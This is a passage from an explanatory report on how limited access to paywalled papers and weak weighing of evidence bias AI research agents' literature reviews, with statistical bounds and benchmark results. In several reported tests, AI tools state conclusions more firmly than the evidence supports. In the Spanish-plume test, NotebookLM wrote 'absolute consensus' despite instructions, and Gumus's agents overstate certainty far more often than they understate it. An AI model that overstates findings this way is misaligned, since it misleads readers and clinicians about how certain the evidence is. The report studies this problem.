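If 60% of studies are open (*p* = 0.6) and average 0.40, while the closed ones average 0.30, the true mean is 0.36. An agent that reads only the open studies reports 0.40, which is 0.04 too high. If the closed studies also average 0.40, the error is zero, however many of them there are. Missing papers therefore bias an average only if access is related to findings. The same condition applies to human reviewers with FUTON ("full text on the net") bias. In a meta-analysis, which gives precise studies more weight, *p* is the open studies' share of the total weight rather than of the number of papers.

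An error of 0.04 would seldom change anyone's mind about whether a treatment works. To cancel the open studies' effect of 0.40, the closed ones would have to average −0.60. At *p* = 0.27, however, a closed average of −0.15 would be enough. Small errors also matter more when a conclusion depends on a cut-off. If a health service pays only for treatments with an effect of at least 0.38, estimating the effect at 0.40 instead of 0.36 turns a refusal into an approval.

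Missing papers can change a conclusion even if access is unrelated to findings. An agent with 60% of a set of equally large studies has a margin of error about 29% wider than one with all of them, so it may fail to detect a real effect. It can also miss a rare finding. If the agent can read each paper with probability *p*, the chance that it can read none of the *k* papers reporting an unusual side effect is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *p* = 0.6, that is 40% for a single report and 6% for three. An agent is therefore much more likely to be wrong when it claims that no study has reported a harm than when it estimates an average effect.

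### The worst case

The error formula requires the closed studies' average, which the agent doesn't have. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes a way to proceed without it. Manski is an economist who works on partial identification, which means reporting the whole range of answers that fit the data.

Suppose a share *s* of the readable papers supports a claim. These papers make up *ps* of the literature. Anywhere from none to all of the unread papers could support the claim too, so the share in the whole literature lies between

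*ps* and *ps* + (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.8, the range is 40% to 90%. The agent found support in four out of five of the papers it read, but it can't rule out that most of the literature doesn't support the claim. The range is always as wide as the missing share, whether the agent has read fifty papers or fifty thousand. An agent that can read only half the literature can't prove by counting that a majority of papers support a claim, even if every paper it reads does.

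Effect sizes are harder to handle because they have no natural maximum or minimum, so the worst case is unlimited unless the agent assumes limits. If the closed studies in the earlier example average between 0 and 0.50, the true mean lies between 0.24 and 0.44.

Such wide ranges are unpopular. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954 but later judged the resulting error figures too large to be useful. Manski replies that researchers should accept a wide range when well-supported assumptions can't narrow it. The usual alternative is to assume that data are missing at random, which here means that closed papers support the claim as often as open ones. An agent that reads only the open half and reports that 80% of studies support the claim has made this assumption, probably without mentioning it. Manski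 considers this assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. Davis's trials came close to that ideal by opening articles at random, but authors, funders and publishers normally decide which papers are open.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

Between assuming nothing and assuming that the missing papers are typical, there are many intermediate options. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" states the trade-off: stronger assumptions give more precise but less believable conclusions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the method, recommends reporting how much each added assumption shrinks the range. For *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.8, some possibilities are:

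| Assumption about the unread papers | Share of all papers supporting the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 40–90% |
| They support the claim no more often than the papers read | 40–80% |
| Two-fifths of them are missing for reasons unrelated to their findings | 50–88% |
| Their rate of support is within 20 percentage points of the rate in the papers read | 70–90% |
| They support the claim exactly as often as the papers read | 80% |

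The idea of separating harmless losses from suspicious ones comes from *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), which estimated how common HIV is in Malawi. Some people's HIV status was missing because of careless data collection or because they had moved, and the study treats those gaps as random. For an agent, similar gaps might be dead links and failed downloads. If an agent has read 50 of every 100 papers and lost 20 in these ways, it can set those 20 aside and treat itself as having read 50 of 80. But this works only if the agent's log distinguishes dead links from refusals, and Anthropic's fetch tool, for example, doesn't always do so.

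Another approach uses parts of the literature that are unusually open. Suppose a funder requires open access, the agent can read 90% of the papers the funder supported, and 70% of the papers it can read support the claim. The possible range for all of that funder's papers is then only 63% to 73%. If other papers support the claim equally often, the same range applies to them.

If several groups of papers share the same true answer, it must lie where all their ranges overlap. In Manski's medical example, the survival rate is somewhere within 40–70% for one doctor's patients, 20–60% for a second's and 50–100% for a third's. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%. For papers, the overlap would be misleading if the groups differed, for example because one funder backs unusually promising projects.

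In 2004, Copas and Jackson proposed a worst-case limit on how far unpublished studies could shift the result of a meta-analysis. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (2025) explains that the limit relies on the assumption that larger studies are more likely to be published. *Nonparametric worst-case bounds for publication bias* (2024) returns to their example of 14 trials testing whether corticosteroids help premature infants survive. If about nine more trials had gone unpublished, or 40% of the total, the worst-case confidence interval would begin to include no effect. The same calculation would apply to paywalled studies in a field where larger studies are more often free to read.

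### Why reading more open papers doesn't cure selection

An agent can read thousands of papers, so it is tempting to think that sheer quantity makes up for the ones it can't open. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why it doesn't. For any sample, the error of the average is exactly

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the fraction of the literature in the sample, *σ* is the standard deviation of the findings, and *ρ* is the correlation between a paper's finding and whether the paper is in the sample. If the agent reads every open paper, *f* equals *p* and this formula is the earlier error formula in another form.

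The number of papers doesn't appear anywhere in the equation. A random sample is different, because its typical error is about *σ* ÷ √*n* and shrinks as the number of papers, *n*, grows. Setting the two errors equal gives the number of random papers that would be as informative as the agent's sample:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> ≈ (*f* ÷ (1 − *f*)) × (1 ÷ *ρ*²)

If an agent reads half the literature, and the correlation between whether a paper is read and the paper's finding is 0.05, the papers it read are worth about 400 random ones for estimating the average. This is true whether it read 5,000 papers out of 10,000 or 50,000 out of 100,000. A correlation this small could mean that 52.5% of open papers support a claim and 47.5% of closed ones do.

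Meng's main example is a survey before the 2016 US presidential election. Trump's supporters were slightly less likely than other voters to report their choice, with a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting him and reporting. Meng considers survey data from about 2.3 million people, which were no more accurate about Trump's share of the vote than a random sample of about 400. As such data accumulate, the usual margin of error shrinks but the actual error doesn't. Similarly, an agent that cites 500 open papers may seem more authoritative than one that cites 50, even though both have the same selection error.

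The figure of 400 is an upper limit, and it matters mostly for large literatures. Even a random draw from a literature of *N* papers produces some correlation by chance, typically about 1 ÷ √(*N* − 1), which is 0.05 when *N* is 401. So on a question with fewer than about 400 papers, a correlation of 0.05 does no more harm than a random draw typically would. Many review questions have that few papers, though their correlations could also be larger than 0.05.

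An agent can estimate the correlation directly from a random sample of closed papers, but not from another thousand open ones, because open papers don't show what the closed ones found. Suppose it has read the open half of a large literature and then gets 100 randomly chosen closed papers through a library. If findings vary about as much in both halves, the combined estimate is as precise as one from 400 papers drawn at random from the whole literature, whatever the correlation was.

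*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to a study that applied Meng's measure to large surveys, objects that the measure captures sampling bias but no other kind of survey error. Meng also limits the equation to data that can be trusted. An agent that misreads a results table, or repeats an exaggerated claim from an abstract, adds an error that the equation doesn't include.

### Do open and closed studies have different findings?

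The clearest difference in findings comes from psychotherapy for depression. In *Comparing Methodological Quality*, Léonard and Tirelli (2023) examined 467 results from 357 studies and counted an article as open if it was free on the publisher's site or PubMed. The 199 open results came from larger samples and showed smaller effects than the 268 closed ones. The correlation between access and the rank of a result's effect was 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28). If the correlation with the effects themselves is similar, the 199 open results are only about as informative as a random sample of 20, according to Meng's formula.

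An agent limited to open papers would therefore tend to report a smaller benefit from psychotherapy than the whole literature does. That smaller estimate might be closer to the truth, because small trials tend to exaggerate effects. The error formula measures distance from the average of the literature, which may be wrong. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the age of the trials, which could explain part of the difference because older trials are more often closed and may have been smaller. Larger studies in this field were more often open, as a Copas-Jackson limit for paywalls would require.

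In the same data, open articles had more statistical power, but assessors more often rated them at high risk of bias. Léonard and Tirelli suggest that some open journals demand more transparency, which exposes flaws, while under the rating tool, unclear articles get the benefit of the doubt. They didn't test this explanation, and they describe earlier comparisons of bias in open and closed articles as inconclusive.

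A larger set of trials from the Gulf states showed no significant difference in quality between openly available trials and the others. *Systematic review and pooled analysis of randomized controlled trials* checked 406 trials for random assignment, concealment, blinding and overall risk of bias. Among those from 2006 to 2018, 55.6% of the openly available trials and 56.9% of the others had a low risk of bias in how they generated the random sequence. The result for 1990–2005 is much weaker evidence, because only 13 trials from that period were openly available.

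*Completeness of reporting in abstracts of randomized controlled trials* found that trial abstracts in subscription journals followed the CONSORT reporting standard more fully than those in open-access journals. The study covered only well-known journals and one simple trial design. If the pattern is general, it slightly helps agents that can read only the abstract of a paywalled paper.

Industry funding could indirectly bias the evidence an agent reads, but only if funding is related to access. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, 85% of industry-funded trials reported a positive main outcome, compared with 67% of other trials. Even if funding and access were related, the effect could be modest. Suppose half of the trials are open, and industry funded 60% of the open ones and 90% of the closed ones. The open trials would be positive 77.8%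 of the time and the closed ones 83.2%, so an agent reading only the open half would underestimate the overall positive rate by about 3 percentage points.

It is less clear whether funding and access are related. *Publication of clinical trials on medicinal products* followed up trials authorised in Hungary and found that 71% of the resulting publications were open access. None of the factors it examined raised the chance of open access. But companies had started 320 of the 329 trials with known sponsors, so the study could hardly have detected a difference in access between industry and academic trials.

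Free access to articles on clinical trials differs by country. In *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, 77% of the journal articles on Californian trials were free in some form, compared with 59% for trials at German university hospitals. The study didn't test that difference statistically because the two samples used different definitions. An agent would probably see relatively more of the Californian trials, but this would bias its average result only if Californian and German trials also had different results.

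### What happens when reviews leave studies out

The most direct test would be to repeat many meta-analyses using only the free studies and compare the results with the originals. A few reviews that included only free articles give some idea of how much literature this can exclude.

*Prevalence of Anxiety Among Medical, Dental, and Nursing Students*, a review of Balkan countries, at first accepted only open-access publications. After peer review, its team lifted the restriction and gained one study, for a total of nine. If all nine counted equally, the average prevalence could vary by only 11 percentage points across all possible results of the closed study.

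The restriction excluded far more of the literature in *Melatonin improves fertilization rate in assisted reproduction*. Its reviewers read 24 articles and excluded 16 because the full texts weren't free, so 60% were accessible at that stage. Seventeen of the 24 met the criteria. If the closed articles had qualified at the same rate, the review would have gained about 11 more studies. There is no way to tell from the open articles whether those studies had similar results.

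Some reviewers deliberately limit themselves to free papers. *Vasomotor Symptoms and Their Association with Depressive and Anxiety Symptoms*, a review of studies of menopause, used only free English-language full texts so that any reader could check every figure without a university login. The reviewers accepted the loss of coverage. That is a reasonable choice, and a developer might make it for an agent too, but it ensures only that readers can check each cited figure. The set of studies may still be unrepresentative.

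The nearest comparison for an agent is the meta-analysis of AI-written persuasion by Taherinezhad and colleagues. Their system estimated an effect of 0.143 (95% confidence interval 0.059 to 0.226), a small advantage for AI-written messages, while the expert review had found 0.020, almost no difference. The team calls the results broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance taken from earlier work, but a reader would probably draw different conclusions from them. The PDF that the system couldn't retrieve may have contributed to the gap, but the two reviews' lists of studies also differed in other ways, so access can't be singled out as the cause.

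Researchers have studied other kinds of missing evidence more thoroughly. Schmucker, Blümle and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review finds that study data not published in full text articles*, brought together seven projects covering 187 meta-analyses. Two of the projects found larger treatment effects in published data than in unpublished or informally published data. The team concluded that adding such data changes the results of only a minority of reviews. *Grey literature in systematic reviews* looked at reviews of child health and could compare seven meta-analyses with and without unpublished studies. The estimate barely changed in four and changed a lot in three, but none gained or lost statistical significance.

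*The contribution of databases to the results of systematic reviews* found that searching fewer databases also tended to change effect estimates only slightly, and in no consistent direction. An agent that searches only a few good indexes may therefore lose less than its count of missed papers suggests, provided it can read what it finds.

The results for language look contradictory. HealthDay (2018) reports on a study that found larger treatment effects in trials published in languages other than English (ratio of odds ratios 0.86 across 147 meta-analyses). The researchers suspected that those trials were of lower quality. But *Analysis of the Modified Rankin Scale in Randomised Controlled Trials*, a review of stroke trials, cites Morrison and colleagues as finding no systematic bias in meta-analyses restricted by language.

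Both results can be correct, because the error depends on both the share of studies missing and how much their findings differ from the rest. The stroke review's search returned 192 papers, and only eight were not in English. If 4% of studies are missing and their average effect differs from the rest by 0.10, the error is 0.004. With 40% missing, the same difference gives an error of 0.04. The finding that leaving out non-English studies changes little therefore doesn't carry over to paywalls, which can remove half of a literature.

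Research on unpublished studies is an imperfect guide to the effects of paywalls. Researchers and journals often leave a study unpublished because its result is disappointing, so which studies are missing depends directly on what they found. Whether a study is paywalled depends on the journal, the funder and the year, so the link to its findings is probably weaker. Missing many studies for reasons weakly linked to their findings could do more or less harm than missing a few for reasons strongly linked to them.

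### Similar performance is not similar findings

One recent test bears on whether open papers are representative, but may not settle it. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) introduces AgentSLR, a system for testing how well language models review research on dangerous diseases such as Ebola and Lassa fever. The test uses reviews by the Pathogen Epidemiology Review Group at Imperial College London as its standard. AgentSLR retrieved 16,248 (27%) of the 60,233 articles in the group's collection through open routes and matched them to the experts' labels. The share ranged from 17% to 51%, depending on the disease. It may understate how much is free to read, because articles that the system failed to find or match also count as missing.

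To check whether the 27% were representative, the researchers obtained 1,004 closed articles on four diseases through university subscriptions. They ran one model, gpt-oss-120b, on these and on a matched sample of open articles, and scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses correct items or adds wrong ones.

| Task | F1, open articles | F1, closed articles | Difference (95% interval) |
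|---|---|---|---|
| Screening abstracts | 0.877 | 0.906 | −0.028 (−0.062 to 0.010) |
| Screening full texts | 0.860 | 0.918 | −0.058 (−0.093 to −0.017) |
| Extracting disease measurements | 0.728 | 0.697 | +0.031 (−0.079 to 0.142) |

The model performed about equally well on both groups, except that it was somewhat worse at screening the full texts of open articles. This result differs from that of Godhwani and Benrimoh, whose models missed far more closed papers than open ones when screening abstracts, but it covers only one model and four diseases.

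The check also doesn't show that open and closed articles have similar findings. F1 measures how well the model's extractions match the experts'. Suppose the open articles put a disease's death rate at 50% on average and the closed ones at 60%. A model could extract both figures equally well and get the same F1 in each group. If 27% of the articles were accessible, a review based on those alone would still understate the average death rate by 0.73 × 10, or about 7 percentage points.

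To calculate F1 for extraction, the researchers needed the experts' records of what the closed articles reported. Anyone with those records could compare death rates, incubation periods and other values between the two groups of articles without running a model.

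## Do agent-written reviews misstate what experts think?

An agent could average every study on a question correctly and still misreport what specialists believe. Specialists discount studies they consider weak, hear about unpublished results, and sometimes reject a claim that many papers repeat. Expert consensus, meaning what most qualified specialists believe, therefore has to be measured separately.

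### Measuring consensus

The most direct way to measure what experts think is to survey them. The results depend on who counts as an expert, who replies and how the questions are phrased, and a survey gives opinions without the reasons for them.

A guideline sets out what a panel of specialists recommends. The panel considers costs, side effects and patients' wishes as well as the evidence, so it can accept that a drug works and still advise against it. An agent that takes "not recommended" to mean "ineffective" would misstate the panel's view.

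A systematic review gives a small team's judgement of all the studies that meet stated criteria. Most of the tests below use reviews from Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation that reviews evidence on health care. Cochrane's authors rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, on a scale called GRADE. Such a review describes the evidence, not the opinions of a profession, and it can go out of date. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) drew 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Gumus could compare 29 of the conclusions with those of earlier versions, and 11 had changed.

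Counting papers is the easiest method, but, as with the studies of open-access citations, it ignores how large each study is and can hide a real effect. Suppose ten equally large trials of an effective treatment each have a 40% chance of detecting the effect. On average, six of the ten will report no significant effect, so judging by the count, the treatment probably doesn't work. A meta-analysis that pools the ten trials would detect the effect more than 99% of the time.

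Unless an agent has found a survey, it can write "most experts agree" only by inferring opinion from one of the other three measures.

Any agent will sometimes be wrong by chance. A misstatement is systematic if the errors keep going in the same direction. Let *a<sub>i</sub>* be the level of agreement or certainty that an agent reports on question *i*, and *c<sub>i</sub>* the level according to the chosen measure. Over *n* questions, the average error is

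bias = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ (*a<sub>i</sub>* − *c<sub>i</sub>*)

An agent that is one GRADE step too confident on half the questions and one step too cautious on the other half is always wrong, but it has no overall bias because its errors cancel out. A second agent that makes the same overconfident errors but gets the other half right is too confident by half a step on average. A test that reports only accuracy would score the second agent higher and not show its bias.

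An agent-written review could systematically misstate what experts think because the agent didn't read some sources, weighed the ones it read poorly, or repeated errors already in the literature.

### Overstated agreement with every paper in hand

Researchers can test how an agent weighs papers, separately from how it finds them, by giving it all the papers. In the Spanish-plume study, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM all 102 articles. Each tool wrote a synthesis on ten themes, such as where the air in the plume comes from and where the literature agrees. The researchers instructed the tools to cite a source and page number for every claim, use no outside knowledge, and describe something as consensus only if the articles demonstrated it.

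Two meteorologists rated every theme without knowing which tool had written it. One, David Schultz, had led the human review of the same articles, and the other, Alexandra Anderson-Frey, had played no part in it. They gave scores from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including veracity (whether the text was accurate) and insight.

| Tool | Veracity (Schultz) | Insight (Schultz) | Veracity (Anderson-Frey) | Insight (Anderson-Frey) |
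|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Both reviewers rated every tool higher for veracity than for insight, although Schultz's two scores for Claude Code barely differ. The prompt may have lowered the insight scores, because it penalised unsupported statements and contained no request for interpretation. The reviewers gave identical ratings only 24% of the time and ranked the tools in different orders, so the scores don't show which tool is best.

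The reviewers found the same problem in the theme about agreement, where the output of all three tools was worded more confidently than the articles support. NotebookLM's output included the phrase "absolute consensus", despite the instruction, and described the plume as "the primary driver" of Europe's most severe summer storm hazards. Anderson-Frey challenged both phrases. Paywalls can't explain this, because the tools had every article. The question may have contributed, since asking where a literature agrees encourages a list of agreements. Each tool also ran only once, on one subject.

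Agents could also make agreement look wider than it is by misreading individual papers. The same tools classed many passing mentions of the plume as substantial discussions. Human reviewers marked 7 articles as describing a prefrontal trough, a line of low pressure ahead of a cold front, while NotebookLM marked 39, Claude Code 14 and Codex 1. If the human count is right, an agent can count several times too many or too few papers even with complete access.

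### Reaching the conclusions of systematic reviews

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test that also supplied the sources. The team turned findings from 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions about whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. They gave 24 language models the studies behind each finding and let them also answer that the data were insufficient or the effect uncertain. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the review 62.4% of the time.

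The models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain", an answer they seldom chose. They often confused "uncertain", which means nobody can tell yet, with "no difference", which means the evidence suggests the treatments work about equally well.

One question concerned pupils and staff who had been in contact with someone infected with the COVID-19 virus at school. Some schools let them attend if they took daily tests, while others had them isolate for ten days. Cochrane's authors judged the effect on infections uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. All 24 models got this wrong. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", but it relied on a result for infections with symptoms, and the question was about all infections. The only source was a trial whose full text was free, so access wasn't the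 problem.

DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every source study, read alone, supported the review's answer, but only 41% of the time when none did. A model that followed the majority of papers instead of weighing their quality would produce this pattern. But the researchers also used DeepSeek V3 to classify what each study supported, so misclassified studies may account for some of the gap.

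Asking the models to consider study quality didn't reliably improve their accuracy. DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points when it was prompted to note each study's design, population and grade of evidence.

This test separates how models weigh evidence from what they can access less cleanly than the Spanish-plume experiment does, because the models got only the abstracts of about two-thirds of the studies. Cochrane's authors could have read the full texts and found limitations that the abstracts left out. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cautions that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date.

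### Findings stated too broadly or too firmly

A summary can also misstate the evidence by making a limited finding sound general. In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee found that language models overuse generics in science summaries. A generic is a statement such as "the drug reduces pain", which doesn't say for whom or how often.

*Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generics. It suggests that models may overuse generics because they overestimate how credible they are. It also warns that models may not correct for publication bias, the under-reporting of studies that found no effect, as experts who summarise several studies learn to do. Both problems would tend to make a treatment look better than specialists think it is. However, the study accepts that a model's trust in a generic is sometimes justified. DeepSeek-V3.1, for instance,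 often defended its ratings by citing related findings or an existing consensus.

Gumus looked for a related error in October 2026 in four agents using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The agents searched two biomedical databases, read abstracts, and reported the effect of a treatment and the certainty of the evidence. The scoring rules required "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low. Of the 639 answers in which the agent had read the relevant Cochrane review, 114 (18%) described the effect too firmly. Typically, the agent gave an acceptable certainty level but left out the "may" or "probably" that level required.

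When agents could find the review, 78% of their wording errors were overstatements. The rating scale doesn't explain this, since 52 of the 65 questions had a rating that agents could overstate and 55 had one they could understate.

Across the whole test, agents worded 202 answers too strongly and 55 too weakly. This imbalance is the clearest sign of a systematic error in any of these tests, but doctors might accept 92 of the 202 overstatements, which say plainly that a treatment makes little or no difference. Without those 92, overstatements still outnumber understatements two to one. AI models graded the answers, and no physician had checked the grades when Gumus published the results.

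### Mistakes already in the literature

In one synthesis, the tool described the Spanish plume as a warm, moist layer, but Carlson and Ludlam's original 1968 paper defined it as warm, dry air above a moist layer. The tool reproduced this error from its sources, since several of the 102 articles make the same mistake. Checking the synthesis's citations wouldn't catch the error, because some of those articles do support the claim.

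Better access wouldn't prevent such an error, and could make it worse if the extra papers repeated the mistake. Only someone who knows both what the sources contain and what is wrong with them can detect it. Schultz knew because his earlier review had documented how meteorologists misuse the term, but few subjects have a review like that.

Whether the tool misstated expert opinion also depends on how that opinion is measured. The people who wrote the mistaken articles are presumably specialists too, and a survey might find that many meteorologists now use "Spanish plume" for the moist air. The synthesis would then contradict the original definition but not common expert usage.

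### When the agent misses the most important source

In Gumus's test, agents also gave worse answers when they missed the relevant Cochrane review, the best available summary of the evidence. Of the answers from agents that had read the review, 2.3% failed, meaning that they scored below 0.6 out of 1, compared with 29.8% of the 114 answers from agents that never retrieved it. Nobody assigned the agents to read the review or not, so a difficult question could have caused both the failed search and the poor answer. But on the 42 questions where some runs read the review and others didn't, the runs that read it scored 0.32 higher. The agents needed only the review's abstract, which is free, so they missed it because they failed to find or open the page, not because of a paywall.

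Gumus then hid the reviews and limited the agents to work published before each review's literature search. An AI model examined 17 of the failed answers and found that 10 understated the certainty of the evidence and 2 overstated it. Of 11 passing answers it examined, 1 understated the certainty and 7 overstated it. Across all 28 answers, understatements were therefore only slightly more common than overstatements, at 11 to 9. Overly strong wording fell from 78% to 55% of wording errors.

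Missing the key source seems to have made these agents less overconfident, though not reliably cautious. If that holds more widely, lack of access could partly offset agents' tendency to overstate, and giving them more papers could expose it.

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) compared the same agents on the same questions with and without access to Cochrane reviews. They split each answer into individual facts and used a language model to check these against the review. For OpenAI's o3-deep-research, hiding the reviews raised the share of facts that contradicted them from 3.6% to 6.3% and lowered its F1 score from 0.508 to 0.337 over 268 questions.

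That comparison keeps the agent and the question the same while changing access, but the source it removes is also the one used to grade the answers. It therefore can't show how well agents would do without paywalled trials.

Newer models score higher. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411 on a newer set of 185 reviews, with the reviews hidden. Even a true statement counts as unsupported if it doesn't appear in the review's abstract or plain-language summary, so an answer can score low without misstating the evidence.

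Contradictions are more serious. About 51% of answers from OpenEvidence, a medical assistant for clinicians, and 56% of Google's AI Overviews contained at least one claim that contradicted the Cochrane review, which both tools could have found. But each answer contained many claims, and only 3.0% of OpenEvidence's and 5.5% of Google's contradicted the review.

These errors include both overstating and understating the evidence. Gemini 3 Pro cited "high-quality evidence" that the DASH diet, designed to lower blood pressure, prevents cardiovascular disease, while the Cochrane review rated the evidence low to very low. On surgery to remove a blood clot after a brain haemorrhage, o3-deep-research reported no significant improvement from operating early, but the Cochrane review concluded that surgery may reduce deaths. When Jung and colleagues read 20 of the agents' logs, they found problems with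 synthesis in 18 and problems with searching or choosing sources in 6. The sample is small, but it suggests that poor synthesis is the more common cause.

Results were more favourable in a test where specialists judged whole answers. For *DeepER-Med* (2026), 11 experts rated responses to 100 medical questions. They found 77 of the DeepER-Med system's answers highly accurate, compared with 69 for the best of three rivals, which included OpenAI's Deep Research and OpenEvidence. The system's developers ran the test, which is a reason for some caution about its lead. Each rating is also one expert's judgement, so it doesn't measure consensus.

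### The missing experiment

None of these tests varies access to ordinary papers and then compares the agent's conclusions with an independent measure of expert opinion. Al Kalbani's team used a library login to change what the agents could read, but only counted the articles they found. When the team scored conclusions blind, every tool had every article. A combined test would have the agents write syntheses with and without the login, and have specialists score both blind.

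The closest existing comparison is in an appendix to Polzak and colleagues' paper. They gave the models either abstracts alone or full texts where these were free. DeepSeek R1 was right 4.8 percentage points more often with full texts. Some weaker models did better with abstracts, in one case by 24.8 points, probably because they handle long inputs poorly.

DeepSeek R1's gain probably understates how much a good model loses to paywalls. Full text was available for only 114 of the 329 studies. The team had also discarded many questions because the abstracts lacked the necessary numbers, and a paywall would do the most harm on those questions.

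In a full experiment, the same agent would answer each question several times on the open web and several times with library access. Researchers would compare its answers with a survey of specialists carried out for the purpose. The effect of access would then be

access effect = bias without library access − bias with library access

If an agent's reviews were still biased after it got library access, the bias would come from papers it still couldn't read, poor weighing of the evidence, or errors in the literature. Specialists could tell the last two apart by checking whether each misstatement already appears in the papers the agent read.

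The number of questions needed depends on the size of the effect. By the method that Jung and colleagues used to plan their test, an 80% chance of detecting a difference *Δ* between two conditions requires about

*n* = 7.85 × *σ*² ÷ *Δ*²

questions, where *σ*² is the variance of the paired differences. They observed a variance of 0.0457 when they compared the F1 scores of two models. If the two access conditions varied as much, detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 144 questions, and a difference of 0.02 would take about 900. Surveying specialists on that many questions would be expensive, while Cochrane reviews already exist.

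### Would a human reviewer do better?

An agent that misstates expert opinion might still do so less than a human reviewer. It can screen hundreds of papers in minutes, while people tend to cite work they already know. Ibrahim and colleagues found that human reviewers also narrow their reviews because of paywalls. Baethge and Jergas estimate that about 17% of citations in medical papers misreport the source.

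Some direct evidence favours the agents. Tay, in *Are AI Tools Killing Review Articles?*, describes a test in which experts preferred answers from OpenScholar, an AI system that reviews literature, to answers written by PhD-level researchers 51–70% of the time. A rate of 51% is hardly a preference. OpenScholar did best on coverage, organisation and breadth of sources, but a broad review isn't necessarily fair. In the Spanish-plume test, Claude Code cited 79 articles, NotebookLM 41 and Codex 27. Schultz ranked Claude Code first, but Anderson-Frey ranked Codex first.

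Wong, Ong and colleagues summarise other early tests in *Deep Research Agents*. In one, OpenAI's Deep Research wrote a review of how signs in the eye reveal disease elsewhere in the body, and non-experts could hardly tell it from a human's. In another, on dermatology, more than half of its cited statements misrepresented the source at least subtly. That is about three times the human rate, but the studies behind the two rates may have applied different standards, and OpenAI's models have improved since.

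Agents may also read more papers than a person but take in fewer points of view. Tay quotes Neal Haddaway, a specialist in evidence synthesis, who finds that AI "tends towards aggregation" and misses important minority areas of research. Wong and colleagues expect agents to favour English-language work from Western countries, because it dominates the internet.

If an agent finds a smaller share of dissenting papers than of majority ones, experts would seem to agree more than they do. Suppose 20% of the papers on a question dissent from the majority view, and an agent finds 90% of the majority's papers but only 40% of the dissenting ones. Dissenting papers then make up 10% of what it reads, half their true share. A human reviewer who found a smaller but equal share of both groups would read fewer papers, but about 20% of them would be dissenting.

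Human reviewers may differ more than agents in which papers they miss, because they have different training, languages and libraries. Agents that share a model or a search index are more likely to miss the same papers, so ten of their reviews could agree without being independent. Publishers' uneven blocking reduces this problem a little, because it causes different companies' agents to miss different papers.

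The tests against Cochrane also set a high standard. Polzak and colleagues cite an average of 67 weeks for a systematic review, but most people with a health question would otherwise do a quick search. For them, an agent's review that omits a "may" could still be an improvement. The same omission would be more serious in a report for a guideline panel, whose members need to know how certain the evidence is before they recommend a treatment.

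## Should an agent report what it could not read?

A reader who finds no contrary study in an agent's report will tend to conclude that none exists. That conclusion is reasonable only if the agent would probably have found and read such a study. An access disclosure, which lists the relevant sources the agent found but did not read and explains why, would help the reader judge this.

### What readers infer from silence

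The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analysed this kind of reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). It often works well. In an essay for the Illinois Times, Goldberg points out that if you haven't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed, it probably hasn't. But a friend of his used the same reasoning to deny that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades. Poverty had fallen that much, but few news outlets had covered the decline.

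*How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* explains Goldberg's conditions with the example of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She can know that the claim is false from the silence of the news if:

- some source reports on matters of this kind
- that source reliably uncovers and publishes them
- it has had enough time to do so
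- she has come across no such report
- she would have come across one if it existed.

For someone reading an agent's report, the agent takes the place of the newspaper. The second condition fails if the agent can't open much of the literature, and the third may fail if a study is too recent for the search index. The reader can't tell from the report's text whether either condition holds.

Goldberg also holds that people are justified in this reasoning only if they are sensitive to whether their sources have good coverage. In another of the paper's examples, Jim, a white worker in 1980s Detroit, hears that the police stop Black drivers for no legitimate reason. He rejects the claim because he thinks he would have read about it in the newspaper if it were true. The claim is true, but racial injustice has kept it out of the news that reaches him. If an agent's report doesn't mention its gaps,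 a reader may likewise reject a true claim because it isn't in the report.

Probability gives an idea of how much coverage matters. Let *h* be the chance, before anyone reads the report, that a contrary study exists, and *c* the chance that the agent would report it if it did. If the report mentions no such study, the chance that one exists anyway is

*h*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*h*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *h*)]

In the Spanish-plume test, Codex found 41% of the articles without a library login and 80% with one. Suppose the prior chance that a contrary study exists, *h*, is 0.5, and such a study is as easy to find as those articles were. If the report mentions no contrary study, there is still a 37% chance that one exists without the login and a 17% chance with it, even though the two reports could have exactly the same wording.

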